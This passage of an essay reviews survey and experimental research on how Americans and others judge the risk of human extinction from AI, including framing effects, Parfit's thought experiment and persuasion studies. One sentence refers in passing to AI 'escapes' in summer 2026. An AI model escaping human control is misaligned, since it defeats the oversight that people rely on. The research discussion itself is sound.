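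The result also makes it less impressive that the typical American's estimate in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues was so close to the specialists', since Americans who answered in odds might have given very different estimates. The specialists' figures could also depend on the format. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, thought that the format probably mattered less to specialists, because most had formed a view before anyone asked. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still be large. If answering in odds lowered specialists' estimates by a factor of only a thousand, 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

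His remark also suggests why the public's answers moved so far. A person who has never considered how likely extinction is has no answer ready, so they make up a number on the spot, using whatever the question provides. This isn't dishonest, and the number may reflect a real feeling they had before the survey that the danger is small or serious.

### Why people reject the warning

It is easier to tell whether people are reasoning when they explain themselves. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers showed the 2023 extinction statement to 1,101 Americans on Prolific and asked them to explain their answers. They then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One explanation could count toward several themes:

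| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason people gave for disagreeing with the statement was that it compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others said that climate change would wipe out humanity much sooner. Someone could object on these grounds and still think AI could cause extinction, or want strict rules on it. People who disagreed made up 31% of the sample, and only about 7% of everyone surveyed explicitly said that AI wouldn't cause extinction.

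The statement compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war to convey how serious the risk is. The comparison may have persuaded many of those who agreed, but it gave some others a reason to disagree. Rethink Priorities notes that "alongside other societal-scale risks" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that AI is just as important as nuclear war or only that it belongs on the same list. The organization didn't test a version without the comparison, so it's unknown whether the comparison raised or lowered support overall.

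People who said "not yet" often gave evidence. One couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and 39 years later it hadn't happened. These were sensible judgments about the AI of 2023, but they are arguments against preparing only if there will be enough time to act once the danger is obvious, and few people stated that assumption. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people treated AI's present weakness as a sufficient reason not to worry.

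"Not yet" is also a reason that can stop being true. Someone who wasn't worried in 2023 because chatbots only rearranged information should have been more worried after the escapes of summer 2026. Asking the same people to explain their views again that autumn would have shown whether they had changed their minds for the reasons they once gave.

The clearest misunderstandings came from people who thought that AI could do only what its programmers told it to, or that it would need consciousness, emotions or a body to be dangerous. One person asked why nobody could just shut off the computer, and admitted to not fully understanding AI. These objections can be answered, but they came from a small part of the group. Most of those who disagreed gave reasons that informed people also give, including some of the critics who want to prioritize nearer harms.

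Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% versus 27.8%). The researchers hadn't predicted this difference and wanted a larger study to confirm it. The respondents were also young overall, with a median age of 30. People also don't always know why they hold their beliefs. Someone might find the idea of extinction ridiculous and mention climate change only because the survey required a reason, in which case answering that reason wouldn't change their mind.

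The explanations of people who agreed were less informative, because many just repeated that AI was risky. Rethink Priorities didn't analyze them formally. It would be useful to know how many of these people had Hinton's argument in mind and how many were thinking of *The Terminator*, since the headline figures depend on them.

### What the headline figures are worth

Using AI while fearing that it may end humanity is less contradictory than it looks, because one person who gives up ChatGPT doesn't make extinction any less likely, just as one person who gives up flying doesn't stop climate change. SmarterArticles finds it strange that more than half of Americans say machines may destroy them and then go back to using them. In the Yahoo survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In YouGov's 2023 survey, the people who used AI most were the most concerned.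 Of those who used it somewhat or very often, 63% feared that it might end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used it.

But the puzzle is also smaller because most of the 53% probably don't expect AI to kill them. That would explain why so few Americans gave high percentages in 2023, and why two-thirds of the Observatory's latest sample left AI off their lists of likely causes of extinction. Some of the 17% who told Politico's pollster that the destruction of humanity was "almost certain" may have meant it literally. Others may have chosen the strongest option to show that they were angry or frightened.

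The majorities are good evidence that most Americans don't find the idea of extinction from AI absurd and will call it a worry when someone raises it. That helps campaigners, who might have expected ridicule in 2022. The majorities are not enough to show that most Americans think AI will probably kill everyone. Claiming that the public puts the chance at 2%, 15% or any other number would require answers that stayed the same when the question changed.

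## Whether people weigh the probability of extinction against what would be lost

Knowing reliably how likely people think extinction is wouldn't show how much they want done about it. Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then tried to change their answers. Some years earlier, Schubert and colleagues asked whether people think losing humanity's whole future is much worse than losing most of the people now alive.

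### Five percent and thirty percent

In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Coleman and colleagues surveyed 185 Americans on Prolific. In February 2023 they surveyed 143 people in China. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction over roughly the next century. They also gave a *required likelihood*, the lowest probability of extinction at which they thought preventing it should be society's highest priority.

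| | Median estimate | Median required likelihood | Required more than they estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5% | 30% | 71.4% |
| China | 15% | 40% | 64.3% |

Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China, but the differences between the two countries are small enough to be due to chance. In both countries, most people thought extinction was fairly likely, but not likely enough to make preventing it the top priority.

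A 30% threshold is very high if what matters is the number of deaths. A 30% chance of killing 8 billion people means 2.4 billion expected deaths, so someone who judged by expected deaths and meant the 30% literally would not give top priority to a disaster that was sure to kill two billion. Risk aversion can't explain such a high threshold, because it should make people require a lower probability.

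But the 30% may not be a considered view. The same 185 Americans also said whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 62.7% agreed. Yet 71.4% had given answers implying that extinction wasn't likely enough for that. The two groups must overlap by at least:

62.7% + 71.4% − 100% = 34.1%

At least a third of the sample therefore contradicted themselves. This may be partly because people tend to agree with statements put to them, and one of the questions asked whether they agreed with a worthy statement. Coleman and colleagues also point out that this question mentioned no competing problem.

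Extinction did worse when people had to choose between issues. In March 2024, 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and on average extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transportation and car crashes. Answers varied more for extinction than for any other issue. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers spread out, was 2.73 places, compared with about 2.29 if everyone had put extinction in a random place. A spread that wide means that many people put extinction near the top or the bottom, and relatively few put it in the middle.

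The typical American in the 2022 survey also thought that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and should spend 11%. This doesn't conflict with ranking extinction sixth. The required likelihood measures what people would put first, and someone can want governments to do several times as much about extinction without making it the top priority.

### A city of one million

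In January 2023, Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the likelihood of extinction that people required by making the size of the loss more obvious. They asked half of the 1,000 Americans in their experiment to give a required likelihood for the death of everyone in a city of one million before giving one for extinction. Fundraising researchers use a similar technique, asking donors about one person in need before asking about a group.

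If badness rises in step with the number of deaths, the two answers should be very far apart. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so the same expected loss requires only one 8,000th of the probability:

required likelihood for the world = required likelihood for the city ÷ 8,000

Someone who would put the city first only if its chance of destruction were at least 20% should require a chance of just 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000, for the world. Even someone who requires certainty for the city should require no more than 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000, for the world.

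Among people who had just considered the city, the median answer for the world was 9.5%, which is 760 times the maximum this rule allows. This limit would not apply to someone who believed that even the certain loss of a city over a century shouldn't be the top priority, perhaps because ordinary diseases kill many more people than that. But to arrive at 9.5% that way, they would have to think that a problem deserves top priority only when its expected toll reaches 760 million lives. That position is coherent, but it is hard to believe that half of the participants held it, and scope insensitivity is a simpler explanation.

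The city question cut the median requirement by about half, from 20% among people who hadn't seen it. The share of people whose requirement was higher than their own estimate of the risk also fell, from 75.1% to 62.7%, so more people gave answers implying that extinction should come first.

Participants' priorities were about the same with or without the city question. They weighed reducing extinction risks against health care, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favor the other issue) to +3 (strongly favor reducing extinction risks). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Coleman and colleagues take this as some evidence that people don't set priorities by checking whether a risk is above the level they say they require.

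The result is fairly weak evidence, because the experiment could have missed the effect it was looking for. The city question brought only about 12% of participants over their own threshold. If each of them had then moved two points toward extinction, the average would have risen by about 0.25. With roughly 500 people in each group, the true difference could be from about −0.08 to 0.28, so a shift of that size remains possible.

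The lower requirement may also come from people wanting their answers to be consistent. Someone who has just written "20%" for a city can see that the figure for the whole world should be smaller, so they write "10%". They can do that without changing their mind about extinction, so their priorities would have no reason to change. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with odds and percentages suggested that people often make up such numbers on the spot, and they may do the same with the required likelihood.

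### Teaching people to multiply

Perhaps people would give extinction more priority if they knew how to combine a small probability with an enormous loss. In a March 2023 study of another 568 Americans, Coleman and colleagues gave some participants a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value. One example was a volcano that probably wouldn't erupt but could kill thousands if nobody prepared, so preparing was worthwhile. Of those who took the lesson, 85.4% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to use the method for the questions about extinction.

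These are the results of both experiments:

| | No city question | City question first | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median required likelihood | 20% | 9.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Required more than they estimated | 75.1% | 62.7% | 60.9% | 77.0% |
| Average priority (−3 to +3) | 0.54 | 0.64 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The lesson lowered the median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%, but it changed neither the requirement nor the priority. After the lesson, more people therefore thought extinction was too unlikely to come first, the opposite of what Coleman and colleagues had predicted.

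Coleman and colleagues don't know why the lesson failed to raise the priority people gave to preventing extinction. People may have been unable to apply the method they learned with volcanoes to extinction, or they may already have been reasoning in roughly that way. Coleman and colleagues also suggest that people's priorities may be more or less fixed. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024), a working-paper version, described people's judgments as "relatively fixed and hard to change by reason-based interventions". The published paper treats this as one plausible explanation and allows that people may rely partly on their beliefs about probability and stakes.

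The estimate may have fallen because practice at estimating made people more careful, or because the volcano gave them an example of what "unlikely" looks like. The fall also provides a second test of whether probability matters. People who had taken the lesson thought extinction less than half as likely as the others did, but gave it the same priority. If they had been multiplying the probability by what would be lost, their priority should have fallen, unless the lesson also persuaded them to take unlikely disasters more seriously and the two effects canceled out. That would be a coincidence, and taking unlikely disasters more seriously would probably have lowered the requirement as well.

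The difference between the two experiments fits less well with the idea that priorities are fixed. Among people who got neither the city question nor the lesson, the average priority was 0.54 in January and −0.68 in March, on the same scale. The January group leaned toward preventing extinction and the March group toward the everyday issues. The gap of 1.2 points is about twelve times as large as the effect of the city question. The people in the two separate samples may have differed, but both samples came from Prolific within two months. The surveys also worded and ordered some questions differently. In January, the priority question spelled out that extinction meant "the entire human population being killed".

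Schubert and colleagues found still more support for work against extinction when they asked 183 Americans how important it was to fund it compared with areas such as education, health care and social security. The average answer was 5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equally important. Extinction came sixth of eight when people ranked it, but ahead of health care and education when they compared it with other government spending as a whole. People's stated priorities seem to depend a good deal on how a survey asks about them, though a lesson in arithmetic may not change them.

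### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference is greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. He expected most people to say the first two. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was greater, because the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could still have a long human future ahead of them, which extinction would rule out.

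Schubert and colleagues made this into an experiment. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", since "peace" has pleasant associations of its own, and didn't say what the catastrophe was. They also reduced the 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is another 1.6 billion. A person who counts only deaths must therefore think the first difference greater. For the second to be greater, the loss of the future has to make up the gap. If *F* is how bad that loss is, measured in billions of deaths, then:

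1.6 + F > 6.4, so F > 4.8

Someone who chooses the second difference, and so finds extinction *uniquely bad*, must think that losing the future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. But a person could choose the first and still think that losing the future would be terrible, as bad as three billion deaths, for example.

Philosophers who agree with Parfit put *F* far higher. Nick Bostrom has argued that, on a conservative estimate, humanity could have at least 10¹⁶ future lives. If each of those lives counted only a millionth as much as a life today, losing them would still be as bad as 10 billion deaths. A person who accepts Bostrom's estimate must therefore give possible people almost no weight to avoid Parfit's conclusion.

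Schubert and colleagues gave the question to 1,251 British people and 855 Americans, who were randomly assigned to read one of five versions. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among people who had ranked no catastrophe as best and 100% as worst:

| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: 80% or 100% of people die | 23.5% | 18.8% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44.3% | 34.6% |
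| People become sterile instead of dying | 46.6% | 28.8% |
| Basic, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50.3% | 39.5% |
| Survival leads to a long and wonderful future | 76.7% | 66.9% |

Parfit was right about most people. In the basic version, only about one in five found extinction uniquely bad.

The zebra and sterility versions test whether sympathy for the victims explains this. Most people feel less for zebras than for humans, so they should more easily notice that one outcome leaves some zebras and the other leaves none. More of them did choose the second difference. However, conservation campaigns have told people for decades that species are worth saving, and people may have applied this idea to zebras without thinking to apply it to humans.

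The sterility scenario is a cleaner test because it is still about humans. No one dies immediately, but everyone is sterile, so humanity ends when the last person dies. The share of British participants who found this outcome uniquely bad was about twice as high as in the basic version. The rise among Americans was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The fourth version tested whether people had thought about the future. It asked them to remember the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover if some people survived but would have no future if everyone died. Nearly anyone could have worked this out, yet the shares of British and American participants choosing the second difference both more than doubled. This is the best evidence in either set of experiments that people leave out something they would consider important if they thought of it, though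 some may have taken the reminder as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted. Even after the reminder, about half of the British and 60% of the Americans still chose the first difference, so failing to think about the future can't be the whole explanation.

The last version describes a future without war, crime or depression, in which people are much happier than today. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people care how good the future will be. That is probably true, but this version changed several things at once. It said that humanity would recover after 80% had died, while the reminder said only that it could. It also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the basic version did not. Any of these changes could explain the extra 26 points among the British and 27 among the Americans.

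The Unjournal, an organization that commissions public evaluations of research, criticized the study more bluntly while deciding whether to review it. Its writer, who said the comments were based on a quick skim, asked whether describing a wonderful future was "a bit like leading the witness", but thought the result at least showed that people aren't extremely resistant to the argument. That seems a fair reading, because most people will accept Parfit's conclusion when somebody describes a future worth saving, though few reach it on their own.

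The percentages also leave out people who ranked the outcomes in a different order, about 17% of the British and 12% of the Americans in the basic version. They may have misread the question, or thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world. Counting them as people who didn't find extinction uniquely bad lowers the basic figures to 19.5% and 16.5%, and the figures for the wonderful future to 66.5% and 60.0%, but the wonderful-future figures are still much higher than the basic ones.

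Schubert and colleagues repeated the basic version and the wonderful future with 196 Oxford students, and the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 36.9% to 76.8%. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 85.7% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may lead people to devote themselves to the problem. But many of these people had probably read Parfit or Bostrom, so their interest in existential risk could also have led them to the judgment.

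In the British and American samples, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Careful thought may lead people toward Parfit's view, but high scorers may also differ in education or in how comfortable they are with abstract questions. Either way, the correlation doesn't show that Parfit's view is correct.

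### Whether people who are never born count

Some philosophers disagree with Parfit. They hold that it is good to make existing people happier, but neither good nor bad to create new happy people. If most people share this view, those who chose the first difference made no mistake. Extinction would be bad because of the deaths, and nobody would be worse off for never having been born.

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 157 Americans to imagine adding one person to a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. Participants rated the change on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with a midpoint of 4. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, so people thought a new happy life improved the world about as much as a new miserable life made it worse.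 The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which 369 people considered an empty world and one with 10 billion people, though the effect was weaker in the populated world.

So most people don't seem to regard the creation of happy people as morally neutral, which counts against the idea that they ignore humanity's future on principle. But adding one blissful person to an imaginary world harms no one, and people can think it good without thinking that billions of possible lives outweigh billions of actual deaths. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the study for The Unjournal, had only weak confidence in the result because he expected people's views to depend heavily on which populations they could choose between.

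People might also not mourn a lost future because they give suffering more weight than happiness. In the same research, Caviola and colleagues asked what share of a population would have to be happy for it to be better that the population existed. Half would be enough if happiness and suffering counted equally and were equally intense. When the happy felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy as if they were being tortured, people on average wanted about 75% to be happy. That may be partly because torture is more intense than love, but people still wanted about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering when told that the two were equally intense.

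Someone with this view who expects the future to contain a lot of misery could think that losing it would not be very bad. In a survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. On average, they expected the future to be only slightly better than the present.

A sizable minority doesn't think extinction would be bad. In the first American survey by Coleman and colleagues, 68.6% called it bad, 24.9% said it would be neither good nor bad, and 6.5% called it good. Results in China were similar. A person who is indifferent to extinction has no reason to prioritize preventing it at any probability, even if they learn to multiply that probability by the loss.

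### Bad reasoning, different values or doubt

The strongest evidence against people's reasoning is that their answers are inconsistent. A third or more of one sample said that preventing extinction should come first but also implied that it shouldn't. People who had just considered a city of one million required a probability for the whole world that was hundreds of times higher than any simple count of deaths would justify. People who were reminded that extinction would leave humanity no future were about twice as likely to find it uniquely bad as people who weren't.

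A different ethic may explain some of the rest. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't look closely at how much more people care about those alive now, and that many may think relieving present suffering is more urgent than protecting humanity's future. This would explain the answers to Parfit's question very well, and it would also explain why people ranked health care and poverty first.

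It is a poor explanation for the 30%, though, because everyone alive now would die in an extinction. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, work out what the United States should spend if future generations don't count. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that these would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's chance of dying falls by at least 5/9 of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, the saving is:

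0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 lives

American agencies put a value on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth building. The lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses is about $7 million per life saved, which makes these lives worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount that sum by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost:

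$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The measures are therefore worth more than they cost even if a government counts only the benefit to those people.

By Shulman and Thornley's calculation, people who put the living first should still want to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, and most people in the surveys apparently do. Shulman and Thornley propose about $40 billion a year, far below 11% of American income. They don't argue that preventing extinction should come before everything else, and they think a policy built on the value of future generations would demand sacrifices that voters would never accept. But their calculation can't justify requiring a 30% risk before preventing extinction comes first, if a person's only reason is concern for people alive today.

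This conclusion depends, however, on the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is Shulman and Thornley's judgment. If the measures lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 points, they would cost more than they were worth to living Americans. Someone could accept every other value in the calculation and still reject the plan because they doubted it would work.

The same doubt could explain many of the answers in the surveys. The benefit of acting on a risk depends on how much the action reduces it. If extinction has a 5% chance and nothing can lower it, money spent on preventing it is wasted and would be better spent on a family clinic. The lesson in expected value taught people to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm. It apparently didn't include a figure for how much society could reduce the probability of extinction, so even people who used the method correctly couldn't tell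 how much to spend.

Few people are complete fatalists. In the first American survey, 92.4% said humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction "at least slightly". In the experiment with the lesson, 66.9% leaned toward thinking society could reduce it meaningfully this century. People had the most confidence in governments, which scored 5.78 out of 7 for their ability to reduce the risk if they wanted to. Companies scored 4.87 and ordinary citizens 3.04. But "at least slightly" is a low bar, and "if they wanted to" assumes the will to act, which a cynical person would doubt most. Coleman and colleagues concede that people may think the risk can be reduced in theory but doubt that anyone could find and carry out the right measures.

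Fatalism may be stronger among people who expect God to end the world. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues of 1,409 American adults from several religions and none. Nearly one in three expected the world to end in their lifetime. Each person then read about one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war or unregulated AI, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, including martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget. People who thought a divine force would end the world were less willing to support these measures.

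Billet and colleagues found that people who thought the end of the world was close were more willing to support extreme measures to deal with the risks, as one would expect if they were weighing how likely it was. But this is only a correlation, because the study didn't try to change anyone's beliefs. Religion or temperament could make a person both expect the end and favor drastic action. People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were also more supportive of extreme measures, which fits no simple theory and which Billet and colleagues also found puzzling.

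Poor reasoning seems the best explanation for the likelihood people require, because neither concern for the living nor doubt about the remedy explains why they require such similar probabilities for a city and a planet. Values are more likely to explain why so many of the people who read the reminder about the future still chose Parfit's first difference. Doubt about the remedy could explain why people rank extinction low, but nobody has tested this properly. A researcher could randomly assign people to be told that a program would remove a tenth, half or nearly all of the risk, then ask them to rank it against health care.

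### When the cause is AI

These experiments asked about extinction in general. Schubert and colleagues named no cause, and participants in the two main experiments by Coleman and colleagues saw AI only in a list of examples, alongside nuclear war, an asteroid and an engineered pandemic. Coleman and colleagues say that future studies should compare questions about extinction in general with questions about a single cause, and extinction with catastrophes that some people survive. *The End of the World*, a research proposal from the Oregon Research Institute, would cover some of this, including what people would give up on other global problems. Coleman and colleagues ran their latest survey in March 2024, so their surveys can't show how people thought about the risk after the warnings of September 2026.

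The cause of extinction could matter a great deal, because preventing extinction from AI may not take money away from hospitals. A government has to pay for telescopes and rockets to stop an asteroid, but it could stop a company from building a superintelligence by passing a law. The main loss would be whatever benefits the technology would have brought, so a person could rank preventing extinction last among budget items and still want a ban.

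In a survey of 933 Australians that Noetel reports, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by 10 years if that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and most supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

The Australians appear far more cautious than the Americans, who wanted a 30% chance of extinction before making its prevention the top priority, but this may be partly because the questions differed in more than subject. The Australians were deciding whether to allow somebody to create a risk, while the Americans were deciding how to rank one that already existed. Most people hold a factory that wants to release a poison to a stricter standard than a government choosing between health programs. Consent may matter too, as Slovic would expect. Also, a "catastrophic" risk needn't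 mean extinction.

The Australian answers also cast some doubt on Shulman and Thornley's prediction that voters wouldn't tolerate very cautious regulation of technology, partly because it could deprive them of cures and longer lives. Half of the Australians turned down 20 extra years of life rather than accept a 1% risk. But the choice was hypothetical, and a patient waiting for a real medicine might have answered differently.

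The survey figures do not show whether the Australians paid attention to the probabilities. They may have thought that cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% was worth a ten-year delay, or they may have reacted to the words "catastrophe" and "delay" and chosen safety. Offering some of them a cut from 0.05% to 0.005% instead would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If 80% had still chosen to wait ten years, the size of the risk would have made little difference to their choice.

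## Whether arguments, comparisons and incidents change minds

Most people who answer a survey about extinction have never heard anyone argue the case at length. About 180 people heard Soares argue it at Harvard on March 11, 2026, when he spoke about his book. He talked for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees could fill in an anonymous survey before and after the event.

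### An hour with Soares

Kestin and Soares report that, among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50% to 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The median exaggerates the change because of how the survey collected answers. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median of 89 answers is the 45th from the lowest, so it can be 50% or 70% but nothing in between. If 44 people had chosen 60% or more before the event and one more did so afterward, the median would have risen by 20 points. In fact, 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

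Newcomers moved the most:

| How much they had already heard about the risk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts described themselves as such, and only two of them changed their answers, so their average means little.

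Kestin and Soares found no significant difference before the event between the estimates of people who had already heard the argument and those of newcomers. It would make sense for a good argument to mostly move people who hadn't heard it before, but then those who had should have arrived with higher estimates. After the event, the newcomers' estimates tended to exceed those of people who knew more, rather than just match them. Perhaps the well-informed had also come across good objections, or had been alarmed by their first talk and later calmed down. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people shaken by the talk might have underestimated how much they knew before.

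Newcomers to a subject also responded more in research that had proper comparison groups, though it wasn't about AI risk. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Americans write a story with an AI's help about their own lives after a cut in science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. Other people read an expert's story or wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Writing the personal story made both dangers feel closer, especially to people who knew little about them. Opinions about policy shifted by at least half a standard deviation on satellites, but by less than a fifth of one on science funding. People can evidently feel that a danger is much closer without changing their minds about what to do.

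The Harvard audience was also unusually concerned about the risk before anyone spoke. Its median estimate was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the Harvard question told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. In the audience, 93% already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to hear the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more open to his argument than most. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the average rise among those who stayed would overstate the rise across the whole audience.

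A comparison group would have allowed a better estimate:

effect of the talk = change among attendees − change among similar people who heard a different talk

If people who heard an hour-long talk about black holes had raised their estimates by 2 points because the first survey got them thinking, the effect of Soares's talk would be about 4 points instead of 6.

Soares also had an interest in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote both the study and the book the talk promoted. The paper reports the small average change, the unmoved majority and the experts' decline, and it acknowledges most of these weaknesses, but its abstract leads with the 70%.

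People became more confident in their answers, newcomers most of all. Kestin and Soares find this somewhat encouraging because they see it as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but it could equally be due to Soares's skill as a speaker. Experts still disagree about the question after years of argument, so it isn't obvious that an hour's discussion should make a newcomer more certain.

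### What an article can do

The Existential Risk Observatory ran similar tests on articles and videos in April 2023, when most people had only recently heard of ChatGPT. It split 350 Americans into seven groups of 50 and showed each group a different item. Participants listed three likely causes of human extinction before and after seeing their item. The 12% who named AI in the Observatory's survey that month are those who listed it beforehand.

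The Economist's video had the largest effect, with 52% of viewers adding AI to their list or moving it higher. The figure was 48% each for a CNN interview, a CNBC interview and an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* that called for shutting AI development down. It was about 30% for two items from Fox News. Few people had AI on their list to begin with, so it is striking that about half of those who saw one of the first four items didn't add it or move it up right afterwards.

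People's average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century rose for every item, by 4 to 11 points. Yudkowsky's article produced the largest rise, which is weak evidence that blunt warnings are effective.

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants had some trust in the Economist, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with fewer than two-thirds for Fox. The results only partly fit this explanation. Another *Time* article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised the average estimate by only about 4 points, and a Fox video raised it about as much as the Economist did. The items also made different arguments, so trust in the outlet is only one possible reason for the differences. With 50 people per item, even the gap between 48% and 30% could be due to chance.

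Participants could also easily guess what result the Observatory hoped for. Someone who lists three causes of extinction, watches a video about AI and then lists causes again may add AI to be polite. This problem is worse in studies that ask the same people the same question twice than in experiments that compare separate groups.

### Ten arguments and one about music

An article usually contains several arguments, so testing a whole article can't show which of them persuade people. In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested ten arguments separately. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from AI Impacts, describes the test. The arguments came from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, also from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. One argument, which Soares also makes, is that people will build highly capable AI systems with the wrong goals.

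Each participant estimated how likely advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, both before and after reading one argument. In the main round, with 500 Americans, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. That is about 100 people going up and 75 going down, a difference that chance could just about explain. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

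Grace and Young included an eleventh argument as a control. They introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the risk, so they may have noticed that it gave no reason to expect a threat. But only about 45 people read each argument, too few for a reliable ranking.

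The ratings and the estimates often didn't match. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was and cut their estimate from 26% to zero. People's estimates also depended on whether they answered with a slider, a text box or buttons. Someone using a slider may change their answer only because they can't remember exactly where they first set it.

Counterarguments had a much larger effect. In a small early round, every argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When Grace and Young removed the objections, estimates rose overall. People may already have allowed for the danger but never have heard the objections. That would be a reasonable response, though one reader found it embarrassing for humanity that a few counterarguments could reverse the result. It would be embarrassing if people lowered their estimates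 because any list of objections, however weak, made the argument look refuted. Grace and Young didn't compare good objections with bad ones, so their test can't rule that out.

The same reader suggested following each objection with a reply. That is roughly what happened at Harvard, where Kestin raised objections, Soares answered them, and estimates rose. The audiences were very different, but we would expect both results if people tend to side with whoever speaks last.

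The argument from expert opinion, which some campaigners rely on, did worst at raising estimates. The argument was that experts put substantial odds on extinction, such as 5%. Another reader pointed out that this might have reassured people, because the average participant's own estimate was 24% and it would be sensible to lower it toward the experts' figure. If that explanation is right, people who started below 5% should have raised their estimates, which can be checked in the data AI Impacts has published. It may also explain why the list of signatories works well for García Martínez, since the 2023 statement gives no number.

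Arguments about familiar human failings, such as people misusing powerful tools or events moving too fast to manage, raised estimates the most. Arguments about AI as a dangerous new kind of agent raised them less, including a "second species" argument that resembles Hinton's advice to ask a chicken. This fits Quinnipiac's later finding that more Americans worry about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing it on their own.

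### Changing the words or changing the claim

Some critics believe that describing AI in human terms makes people misjudge it. The word "hallucination", for example, may suggest that a chatbot perceives things. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Americans in the first half of 2026. Some people read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Both versions stated the same facts, so the study tested framing in the strict sense.

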